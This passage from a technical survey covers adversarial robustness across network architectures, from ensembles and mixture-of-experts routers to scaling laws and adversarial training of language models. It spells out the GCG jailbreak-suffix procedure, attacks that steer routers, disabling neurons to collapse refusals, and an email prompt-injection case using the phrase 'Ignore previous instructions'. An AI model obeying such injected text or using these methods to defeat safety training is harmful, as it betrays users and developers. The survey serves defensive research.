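A designer can divide a network into modules instead of separating the features inside it. Each module has its own weights and can process an input. Modules might help in two ways. If several of them contribute to the answer, an attacker has to fool most of them with a single altered input. If each one handles only some kinds of input, it has a simpler task and may not need to be as sensitive to small changes.

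Building a network from modules might not help much, for two reasons. Modules trained on the same data may share weaknesses, so that one change to the input fools them all. And if the network uses a router to choose a module for each input, attackers can target the router too.

### Joining a transformer and a convolutional network

An ensemble of complete networks is the simplest modular design. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, paired a large vision transformer with a large convolutional network. For each image, the ensemble picked one of the two networks at random and returned that network's answer. Neither network had adversarial training, and each had 0% accuracy on its own on CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD attacks with perturbations of up to about 8/255.

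Pairing the two networks looked promising because they shared few adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the convolutional network also fooled the transformer 13.7% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 44.7%. The rates between that transformer and a smaller one were 78% and 89%.

The ensemble was more robust than a single network to two black-box attacks. The first, RayS, uses only the predicted label and was allowed 10,000 queries per image. Against it, the ensemble's robust accuracy was higher by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. The second attack trained a substitute network on the ensemble's outputs for all the training images, then built adversarial images against the substitute. Against this attack on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single network. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.2%.

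Some of this gain may come from the random choice between networks rather than the mix of architectures. A search that relies on labels can go wrong when the same image gets different answers. An attacker could get around this by submitting each image ten times, which would reveal both networks' answers more than 99% of the time.

A white-box attacker can target both networks at once. At every step, Mahmood and colleagues combined the gradients of the two losses:

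x ← x + step · sign( α₁ ∇L₁ + α₂ φ ⊙ ∇L₂ )

Here L₁ is the convolutional network's loss and L₂ is the transformer's. α₁ and α₂ balance the two losses, and φ gives more weight to the pixels that the transformer attends to. The attack succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 84.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images.

Low transfer between two networks doesn't rule out an image within the budget that fools both, because the transfer rate only measures how often an image built to fool one also fools the other. For example, the linear classifier from the first section has 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01. A second classifier could have weights of the same size whose signs match the first's on exactly half the inputs. At a budget of 8/255, the best attack on the first classifier moves its score by 0.96 but leaves the second's unchanged, because the effects on the second cancel out. But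 an attacker who knows both classifiers can change only the 1,536 inputs where the signs match, which moves both scores by 0.48.

Fooling both classifiers therefore takes twice the budget in this example. Attackers have plenty of room for that against undefended networks, since most of those that Shao and colleagues tested lost nearly all their accuracy at about a twentieth of the ImageNet budget used here. The doubling might matter more if the members had adversarial training. "Ensemble everything everywhere" also failed once an attack targeted its layers together.

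### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces a layer with several alternative versions of it, called experts, and runs only a few of them at a time. For each token x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score.
2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The K experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the rest do nothing.
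4. The layer adds up their outputs, usually weighted by the probabilities.

Computation depends mainly on K, so a designer can add experts, and with them parameters, with little extra computation. This is attractive under the universal law of robustness, which concerns the number of parameters. But the choice in step 3 is abrupt, so a tiny change to the input can switch the token to another expert and make the output jump.

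Puigcerver and colleagues analysed a smooth version in which every expert runs. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest constant of any expert plus a term for the router. With two experts f₁ and f₂, the router's term at a given input is

p(1 − p) · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

where p is the first expert's probability and s₁ and s₂ are the router's rows. Suppose that the experts' outputs are 5 and −5, that the rows differ by a vector of length 2, and that the router is undecided, so p = 0.5. The term is then 0.25 × 10 × 2 = 5. If the outputs differed by only 0.4, it would be 0.2. It would also be about 0.2 if the outputs were 5 and −5 but p were 0.99. The router therefore adds a lot of sensitivity only where it is undecided between experts that disagree.

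The experts' own constants can be smaller than that of a single dense network, meaning one that uses all its weights on every input. Puigcerver and colleagues prove this for linear experts when the data fall into E groups that lie along directions at right angles to one another, and each group goes to its own expert. The weights w of the best single linear function then satisfy

‖w‖² = ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖w_E‖²

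where wᵢ are the weights of expert i. If the experts are equally sensitive, each one's constant is smaller than the dense one by a factor of √E. With four experts of length 1, the dense function has length 2. It has to respond to all four groups' directions at once, so an attacker can push along all of them, whereas an expert ignores the directions that its group doesn't use.

The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap more. The theorem also assumes that the routing is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attacks that change which expert receives the input. In this example, an input sent to the wrong expert would get a score of zero.

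The ImageNet experiments compared a dense vision transformer with a mixture-of-experts version. The mixture replaced every other feedforward layer, which processes each token separately, with 32 experts, two of which ran for each token. After ordinary training, the mixture had a lower error rate than the dense transformer over a wide range of attack budgets under 40-step PGD, with the same pattern under 100-step Auto-PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255, the mixture again did better, and its clean accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 48.3% for the dense transformer.

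They describe the two networks as using the same amount of computation, but the mixture needs 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense network needs 8.9 billion. A larger dense network, which needs 17.9 billion, roughly matched the mixture. The mixture is probably more robust than a dense network that uses the same amount of computation, but by less than the direct comparison suggests. They did not test a dense network at 12.4 billion operations.

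In the first expert layer, PGD changed up to about 20% of routing decisions and Auto-PGD about 50%, yet the mixture was still more robust. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts give similar outputs where the router is undecided. Similar outputs would make the network more stable, but they are hard to reconcile with the theorem, in which experts help by specialising. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, networks with four experts were about as robust as those with 32.

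None of these attacks tried to send tokens to the wrong experts. The closest was an attack on the part of the training loss that spreads tokens evenly among experts, and it gave the attacker no significant advantage.

### Training routers and experts against attack

Ordinary adversarial training can work badly on a mixture-of-experts network. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built convolutional networks in which each expert is a subset of a layer's channels. They first trained only the routers against attacks, which raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 0% to 37.64%. More than half of the attacks that failed to change the routing still fooled the network. Training the experts as well improved overall robustness but made the routers easier to mislead again.

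Their method, AdvMoE, alternates between the two. It updates the routers against attacks while the experts stay fixed, then updates the experts while the routers stay fixed. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, PGD | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 50.13% | 44.72% | 51.75% | 45.13% |
| Dense, half the channels | 48.12% | 42.24% | 50.66% | 44.14% |
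| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 45.57% | 40.42% | 46.73% | 41.11% |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 51.83% | 45.13% | 55.73% | 45.89% |

The mixture leads the full dense Wide ResNet by four points under PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack, so most of its lead disappears under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, the lead under AutoAttack is 0.1 to 0.2 points. But the mixtures need only about a third of the full network's computation. The half-width networks are closer to the mixtures in computation, and AdvMoE beats these smaller networks by 1.2 to 2.9 points under AutoAttack across the two datasets. That is about as much as a good redesign of a residual network gained on CIFAR-10.

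Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, used four complete ResNet-18s as experts, with a router that picks one. With ordinary training, the mixture seemed to keep 52.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, which would be unusually high for an undefended network. Accuracy fell to 14.25% under AutoAttack, and to 2.95% when the attack targeted only the experts and the altered images were then run through the whole network.

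An attack on the whole network should never do worse than an attack on one part, because the attacker can submit the same image that the attack on the part produced. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 2.95%, and the higher figures are due to gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues point out that picking a single expert blocks the gradient, so they also attacked a smoothed version that averages all the experts. This attack was also weak, since it still left accuracy at 46.02%.

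They then added a term to adversarial training that keeps the second-ranked expert's output steady under attack, in case the router switches to it. The new mixture scored 69.09% under PGD and 54.36% under AutoAttack, while AdvMoE scored 44.17% under AutoAttack in the same setting. They compared only mixtures, so the results can't show whether a single ResNet-18 with equally good training would have done as well.

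In *Robust Experts* (2025), Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues put expert layers into ResNets for CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, one expert layer near the end of the network improved accuracy under PGD and Auto-PGD attacks, but a second layer didn't consistently help. With one load-balancing method, the router ended up sending most images to a few experts, which then got most of the adversarial training. Some of these experts were more robust when used for every image than the full mixture with its router. A network that always uses the same expert is a dense network, so in those cases routing made the network less robust.

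The clearest evidence that routers are a target comes from video. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, attacked networks that recognise human actions in short clips. Their joint attack raises the classification loss and also steers the router towards the expert that it had ranked lowest for the unaltered clip. They tried it on a mixture with ordinary adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255:

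| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on the router alone | 42.20% |
| PGD on the whole network | 22.09% |
| Improved attack on the router alone | 18.13% |
| Joint attack | 4.95% |

In the main comparison, a mixture of experts trained in the same way kept 21.43% accuracy under AutoAttack but 6.15% under the joint attack, so AutoAttack alone is not an adequate test of such a model. A dense network, which has no router to attack, scored 23.30% under AutoAttack.

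Wang and colleagues also trained a mixture against these attacks. In each pass through the data, they trained the router, then the weak experts, then the whole network. The mixture's accuracy was 33.96% under the joint attack and 34.29% under AutoAttack, with 62% less computation than the dense network. This comparison doesn't show how much the modules helped, because the dense network had only ordinary adversarial training. The mixture's training also used stronger attacks and penalised sensitivity to small changes, and a dense network might benefit from both.

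### Capsule networks and unusual paths

Some modular networks are designed to detect attacks rather than withstand them. Capsule networks group neurons into capsules, each representing an object or part of one, along with properties such as its position and tilt. The capsules in one layer predict what the capsules in the next layer should represent, and a capsule becomes active when the predictions for it agree.

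Early work found capsule networks more robust to simple attacks than convolutional networks, though Michels and colleagues disputed this. *DARCCC* (2018) proposed using capsule networks to detect attacks. The network reconstructs the image from the capsule for the class it predicted, then compares the reconstruction with the input. If an attack makes the network classify a 7 as a 0, the reconstruction looks like a 0 and doesn't match the input. This method worked against black-box and standard white-box attacks on three datasets of small images.

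An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the redrawn image close to the input. *DARCCC* acknowledges that such an attack defeats the detector, but argues that this extra goal often makes the intended misclassification impossible. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) tested an attack of this kind, and capsule networks still had the best detection rates of the models compared.

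That attack went through the network's final capsules. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) attacks the votes directly, which avoids the routing between layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, adding the vote attack to a detector-aware attack significantly raised both its success rate and the share of altered images that the detector missed. Some of the missed images were visibly altered, so the detector may still make an attack more noticeable.

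In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of attack in the path an image takes through a network. They gave most convolutional layers a small module that switches each filter on or off depending on the image. The active filters across all the layers make up the image's path, and training makes this path depend on the image's class. When they altered pictures of dogs until the network classified them as trucks, their paths differed from those of unaltered pictures of both dogs and trucks.

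A simple classifier trained to recognise such paths in ImageNet pictures had an AUC of 0.953, meaning it ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 95% of the time. An earlier path-based method scored 0.904.

Li and colleagues report no attack that tries to imitate a normal path, but one would be easy to design by adding a penalty to the loss for any difference from the path of a real truck. The switches are all-or-nothing, but an attacker could use BPDA with the smooth approximation that the network already uses in training. The video experiments also show that an attacker can steer a router towards a chosen expert, so checking for unusual paths would probably catch only attackers who don't try to imitate normal ones.

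### Large language models

Mixture of experts matters most in practice for language models. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists recent DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Kimi models among those that use it. Whether such a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on which experts run, and a jailbreak prompt can change which ones do. Someone with the weights can also disable neurons directly, and earlier studies found that disabling 1% to 5% of them was enough to make refusals collapse.

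Many of these models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router. SEAL trains small additions to only the shared experts, totalling at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. It lowered the attack success rate by up to 60%, while average scores on five capability benchmarks fell by at most 1.4%. Combined with a defence of the router, it cut the attack success rate to 4.8%. But a shared expert is in effect an ordinary dense layer, so the method works by making refusals depend less on the modular part of the model.

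Meng and colleagues compare mixtures with and without their defence, which leaves open whether a dense model would be safer to begin with. In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare mixtures with dense language models on safety, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar data. They conclude that a mixture can be more reliable than a dense model with suitable training and inference settings, and that its robustness is sensitive to basic training choices.

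A more recent comparison comes from diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the only mixture-of-experts model refused 99% of direct harmful requests, while three dense models refused 60% to 80%. But the models had different training, which could explain the gap, and refusing direct requests is only weak evidence of resisting attacks.

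No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare large mixture-of-experts and dense transformers with matched training, under attacks designed for each. The result would also depend on the dense model chosen. The diffusion mixture-of-experts model has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, so a dense model could match its size or its computation, but not both.

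## Do findings from small networks hold for large ones?

Most of the experiments described so far used small photographs, networks with fewer than 300 million parameters, or both. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and three co-authors complained that research on adversarial training still centred on networks like ResNet-50 and datasets like CIFAR-10, while the rest of machine learning had moved on to far larger ones. Applying these findings to a large language model assumes that they hold for harder data, for more parameters, and for text instead of images, and each of these assumptions needs its own evidence.

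### From CIFAR to ImageNet

Parametric activation functions, whose shape the network adjusts as it trains, are the clearest candidates for findings that reverse between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which two parametric versions of SiLU did better than plain SiLU in a Wide ResNet but worse in ResNet-18. On ImageNet, they found that ResNet-50 had 34.07% robust accuracy with plain SiLU, and 33.76% and 32.22% with the parametric versions.

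The evidence for this reversal is weak. The smaller gap, 0.31 points, is no larger than the variation between training runs that Peng and colleagues measured for similar networks. The larger gap is probably real, but the two CIFAR-10 networks had already given conflicting results, so the choice of network may matter as much as the choice of data. The evidence for the apparent reversal with squeeze-and-excitation blocks is no stronger, because Peng and colleagues found a small gain from them on CIFAR-10 too.

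Peng and colleagues' rules for depth and width, combined with overlapping windows in the first layer and smooth activation functions, improved every network they tested on all three datasets, though by very different amounts. Across 11 combinations of network and training method, the average gain under AutoAttack was 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, three networks gained 7.5 points on average. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so having more classes doesn't explain the larger gains on ImageNet. Those gains may be larger partly because Peng and colleagues chose the designs on ImageNet and then tried them on the smaller images. The results therefore show that rules found on hard data also help somewhat on easy data, but most researchers need to know whether the reverse is true.

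Training methods don't always carry over either. Generated images helped greatly on CIFAR-10, but *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to use them on ImageNet brought only limited improvements. When Wu, Huang and colleagues increased the amount of generated data and the network size, the training loss began to oscillate. This led to adversarial overfitting, in which a network resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. They propose ways to reduce the problem.

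The ranking of the two main families may change even on small datasets. Wide ResNets held the robustness records there for years, and many researchers considered vision transformers unsuitable. Wu, Song and colleagues report in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that transformers have now overtaken them.

### Scaling laws for robust image classifiers

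A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

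loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and it is higher when the generated images are worse.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training data. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With the worst images in the study, most of any added compute should go into a larger network, because more bad images add little. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network of 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point higher.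 So comparing two architectures at the same size can mislead if that size suits one design's training data better than the other's.

Bartoldson and colleagues then used the formula to estimate how much compute a network would need to match people on attacked CIFAR-10 images. They found that even with unlimited perfect data, it would need about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is roughly a billion times more than their own best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The exact figure is unreliable because the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, which is also about where people score, and close to a plateau a tiny error in its estimated height changes the required compute enormously. But scaling alone would still be impractical even if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand.

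To find out why there should be a ceiling, the researchers had three people and GPT-4 label each of the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect made the image look like a different object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%.

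All three people were on the research team, and the human score assumes that they would have been right about every image the network got right, so the score may agree with the fitted ceiling partly by luck. But if the explanation is correct, no architecture can remove the ceiling, because a network that still labeled a picture "horse" when it now shows a dog would be wrong.

All eight networks in the study were Wide ResNets with the same activation function, so the laws don't show what a different architecture would do. But the formula suggests that a design that lowers A would have the same effect as multiplying the network's size by a fixed factor, while for one that raises α, that factor would grow with the network. A design that lowers B would learn more from each image, but this advantage would shrink as the training data grew. The redesign by Peng and colleagues helped less with more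 training data, which looks more like a change in B, although one noisy series isn't enough to be sure.

### Web-scale training

On ImageNet, the largest gain in robustness came from increasing model size and data together. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* adversarially trained a plain vision transformer, ViT-g, on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion captioned images. To save compute, the first stage of training used images only 84 pixels wide, and larger ones were used at the end. The network beat the previous records under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1. The project's repository lists 83.9% clean accuracy and robust accuracy of 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7% for these three kinds of attack.

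Plain vision transformers did poorly when fine-tuned on a few thousand images, so a ranking of architectures on small datasets is a poor guide to which will do best with a billion images. However, the evidence doesn't show that attention helps at scale, because model size and the amount of training data grew at the same time.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends this approach to CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. The adversarial training used about 5.1 billion samples at low resolution, then 512 million at higher resolution, and finally 128 million at a budget of 8/255. The resulting network can serve as the image encoder of a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures.

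McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, compared three vision-language models of similar design on attacked images from a standard question-answering test. The model without adversarial training answered 0% of questions correctly. The model with an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder answered 23% correctly, and the model from *Double Visual Defense*, which was also trained adversarially while learning to follow instructions, answered 61% correctly. Extra computation for reasoning helped mainly when a model was already somewhat robust. McDonald and colleagues also tested models with up to 90 billion parameters and concluded that size doesn't explain their results.

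In a different study, larger models and datasets seem to improve robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 with each tenfold increase in parameters. By their formula, the rate would be about 36% with the smallest dataset and 23% with the largest. The two effects overlap because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

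But their attacks used random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur, and drawings or paintings of the same objects. None searched for the worst change to a particular image. These results show that larger models handle unusual images better, but they are little evidence of how those models would perform against an attacker with access to the gradients.

### What size does for language models

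The most thorough study of text models is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025). They tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same text, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Six of the seven tasks were classifications with two possible answers, because even the smallest models could do these fairly well. The models had to detect spam, judge whether a film review was positive, assess the helpfulness of replies, assess their harmlessness, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. The seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 would refuse harmful requests.

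Every attack added a string of tokens to the text. The simplest tried random strings, and another, BEAST, built a string token by token while keeping the most promising candidates. The strongest was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients only to choose among real tokens:

1. Start with ten arbitrary tokens after the text.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each token, and use it to shortlist replacements that look promising.
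3. Run the model on a selection of texts with one token replaced, and keep the best.
4. Repeat, using more rounds for a stronger attack.

Without adversarial training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack became more successful as models grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack, but those models had already received safety training, so size alone may not be the cause.

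Other studies also give mixed results. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked three Qwen2.5 models with ten steps of GCG, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% at 0.5 billion parameters to 73% at 7 billion. Ready-made jailbreak templates, which take far less computation, fell only from 99% to 94%, so model size would make little difference to an attacker who can choose the method. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, which score the answers of other models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserting whole sentences worked better against larger models.

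*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that larger models are more robust. It covers simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt while an adversary shifts the task away from those seen in training. The shift they can tolerate grows with the square root of their capacity, so four times the capacity allows twice the shift. Tests on 21 real models fit this trend only broadly, and the theory leaves out the softmax that ordinary attention uses.

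### Training language models against attack

Adversarial training made the effect of size much clearer. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of clean and attacked text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more compute.

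Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified this by reanalysing the Pythia results under a plan registered before looking at the outcomes. Canale measured how much adversarial training a model needed before GCG succeeded on at most 10% of spam examples. Across eight sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, the number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters. The compute per example grows roughly in proportion to N, so total compute should grow as about N^0.58. The direct estimate was N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

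Defending a model ten times larger takes about 0.4 times as many examples and four times as much compute. Pretraining it takes ten times as much compute, because all Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text. Defence compute therefore shrinks relative to pretraining compute, from about 0.3% to 0.03% over the whole range of model sizes. This is encouraging for large models, if the trend is real.

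Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest 5, to keep total compute similar, and the strength of the training attack rose more slowly for small models. Canale notes that these differences probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do, so the true exponent is probably higher than 0.60. Among the four smallest sizes, which had the same schedule, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The choice of training attack also mattered. When models were trained on random strings, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% at every model size.

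A robust model also has to resist attacks it wasn't trained on. Models of every size that were trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, more than small ones did. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

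Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. For a given model, the attack compute needed to keep a 2% success rate grew as

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s

with s below 1 at every size they tested. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Attackers therefore gain when both sides double their spending. But at the same level of defence spending, larger models were more expensive to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if this continues. That is an extrapolation from one task and one training method. They also point out that GCG is an expensive way to produce training examples, and a cheaper method could help the defender sooner.

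All of these comparisons vary the size of models that share essentially the same design. They show that large transformers can learn more from adversarial training than small ones, but not whether one architecture's advantage over another would hold in larger models.

### Massive activations: a mechanism traced across sizes

Tracing the same internal mechanism from small networks to large ones would give stronger evidence. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They study massive activations, a handful of values inside a network that become orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed these in large language models, and Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in small image networks.

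They connect these values with delayed robustness, which Humayun and colleagues described in 2024. A network with ordinary training first learns to classify new images well, and its test accuracy levels off. If training continues long enough, its accuracy under small attacks begins to rise, even though it was never trained on attacked images.

To follow this process, they use a measure called local complexity. A ReLU neuron has a boundary where its input is zero, and crossing it switches the neuron on or off. Local complexity counts how many such boundaries pass close to an image:

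1. Choose 12 directions at right angles to one another, and take a small step forwards and backwards along each, which gives 24 points around the image.
2. Run all the points through the network.
3. In each layer, count the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others.
4. Add up the counts.

During training, local complexity falls, rises and then falls again. Robustness appears during the second fall, as the boundaries move away from the training images.

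A massive activation can produce this fall. The distance from a layer's input x to a neuron's boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where w is the neuron's weight vector and b is its offset. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and x = (0.5, −0.3). The distance is 0.06, so a tiny change to x could switch the neuron. If the first value of x grows to 50, the distance becomes 29.8. Residual connections pass the large value on to later layers, where it has the same effect. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough value keeps every boundary at least a chosen distance away, if no neuron's weights cancel it out. Their proof covers networks with residual connections but without attention or normalisation.

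Moving the boundaries of the linear region away from the image can't fully explain robustness, because the slope within the region matters too. Moving them makes the network linear around the image, but the linear classifier in the first section has no such boundaries, and an attack at the usual budget still changed its prediction.

The experiments show local complexity falling and robustness rising as massive activations appear. This happened in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and in ResNet-18, two vision transformers, a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. To test for cause and effect, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest four or six activations to zero. They then measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether or not those predictions were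 right:

| Model | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Small vision transformer | Largest four | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| Small GPT | Largest four | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| Small GPT | Random four | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
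| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest six | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |

Removing random activations had almost no effect, so the large ones matter. But removing the large ones also cut the small GPT's clean accuracy by more than half. Earlier work had found that later layers rely on massive activations as a kind of fixed offset, and a network without that offset may become unstable for many reasons. A better control would be to remove other activations whose loss reduces clean accuracy by the same amount.

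The attacks were also very small. The budget was 0.03 for handwritten digits, a tenth of the usual 0.3, and 0.0025 for the other image networks, where 0.031 is standard on CIFAR-10. For text, the attacks changed the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which a person typing a prompt can't do directly. The budgets were 0.01 for the small GPT and 0.001 for Pythia 160M, and even then only 6.64% of the intact Pythia model's predictions stayed the same. So the same mechanism may well operate in small and large networks, but it hardly protects Pythia.

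Architecture influences the mechanism. In a fully connected network without residual connections, the massive activations appeared in the first layer and then faded. Humayun and colleagues had found that batch normalisation undoes delayed robustness, so Fahradyan and colleagues left it out of ResNet-18. The layer normalisation in transformers did not prevent delayed robustness. Massive activations also grow with model size in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, but it is still unknown whether this makes the larger models more robust. The Llama 2 models don't have massive activations on every token.

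### What would a convincing study look like?

Canale sets out requirements for measuring how the cost of safety changes with size. The reanalysis of the Pythia data meets some of them. To answer a question about architecture, a study would also have to include at least two designs:

| Choice | What a convincing study would do | The reanalysis of Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least five sizes, the largest at least 100 times the smallest | Eight sizes, about 340 times |
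| Architecture | At least two designs at every size | One design |
| Training recipe | The same procedure at every size | From 60 rounds down to 5 |
| Attacks | Different ones for training and testing | GCG for both |
| Ordinary performance | Little loss of accuracy, and no refusal of harmless requests | Accuracy within 2 points |
| Repeated runs | Several at each size | Two at each size on the main task |

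The main result should be the gap between the designs at each size, since both may improve as they grow. Researchers should also use the smaller sizes to predict the gap at the largest size before they measure it. Canale tried something similar for a single design, fitting the trend without the largest Pythia model, and that model's measured result fell within the predicted range. The usual rules for matched comparisons and adaptive attacks would also apply.

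Such a study would still require extrapolating to the models people use most. The largest language model that Howe and colleagues trained against attacks had 11.6 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion, about 35 times as many, and companies don't publish the sizes of the strongest current models. Those models also write long answers, follow instructions and use tools, whereas most of the evidence on adversarial training at different sizes comes from classifiers that choose between two labels.

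## Can architecture protect a language model from injected instructions?

An application built on a language model usually joins text from several sources into one prompt. An email assistant receives instructions from its developer, a request from its user, and emails that anyone could have sent. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) describe a user who asks for a summary of unread emails. One email contains a phrase such as "Ignore previous instructions" followed by a command, and the assistant replies that there are no new emails.

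In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker reaches the model through material it reads. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's instructions. Either way, the application has information about where each piece of text came from, and several recent designs pass this information to the network through a signal separate from the text.

### Why instructions and data look alike

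A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. The word "delete" therefore gets the same vector in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. The model also uses each token's position, but the position doesn't indicate who wrote the token.

Attention doesn't supply the missing information. The score that sets how much token i draws from token j is

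aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens' current representations, and d is their dimension. Nothing in the formula depends on the source of either token. The model has to infer the source from the surrounding words, and the attacker wrote some of those. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, contrast this with ordinary computing, where keeping programs and data in separate areas of memory is a basic safety measure.

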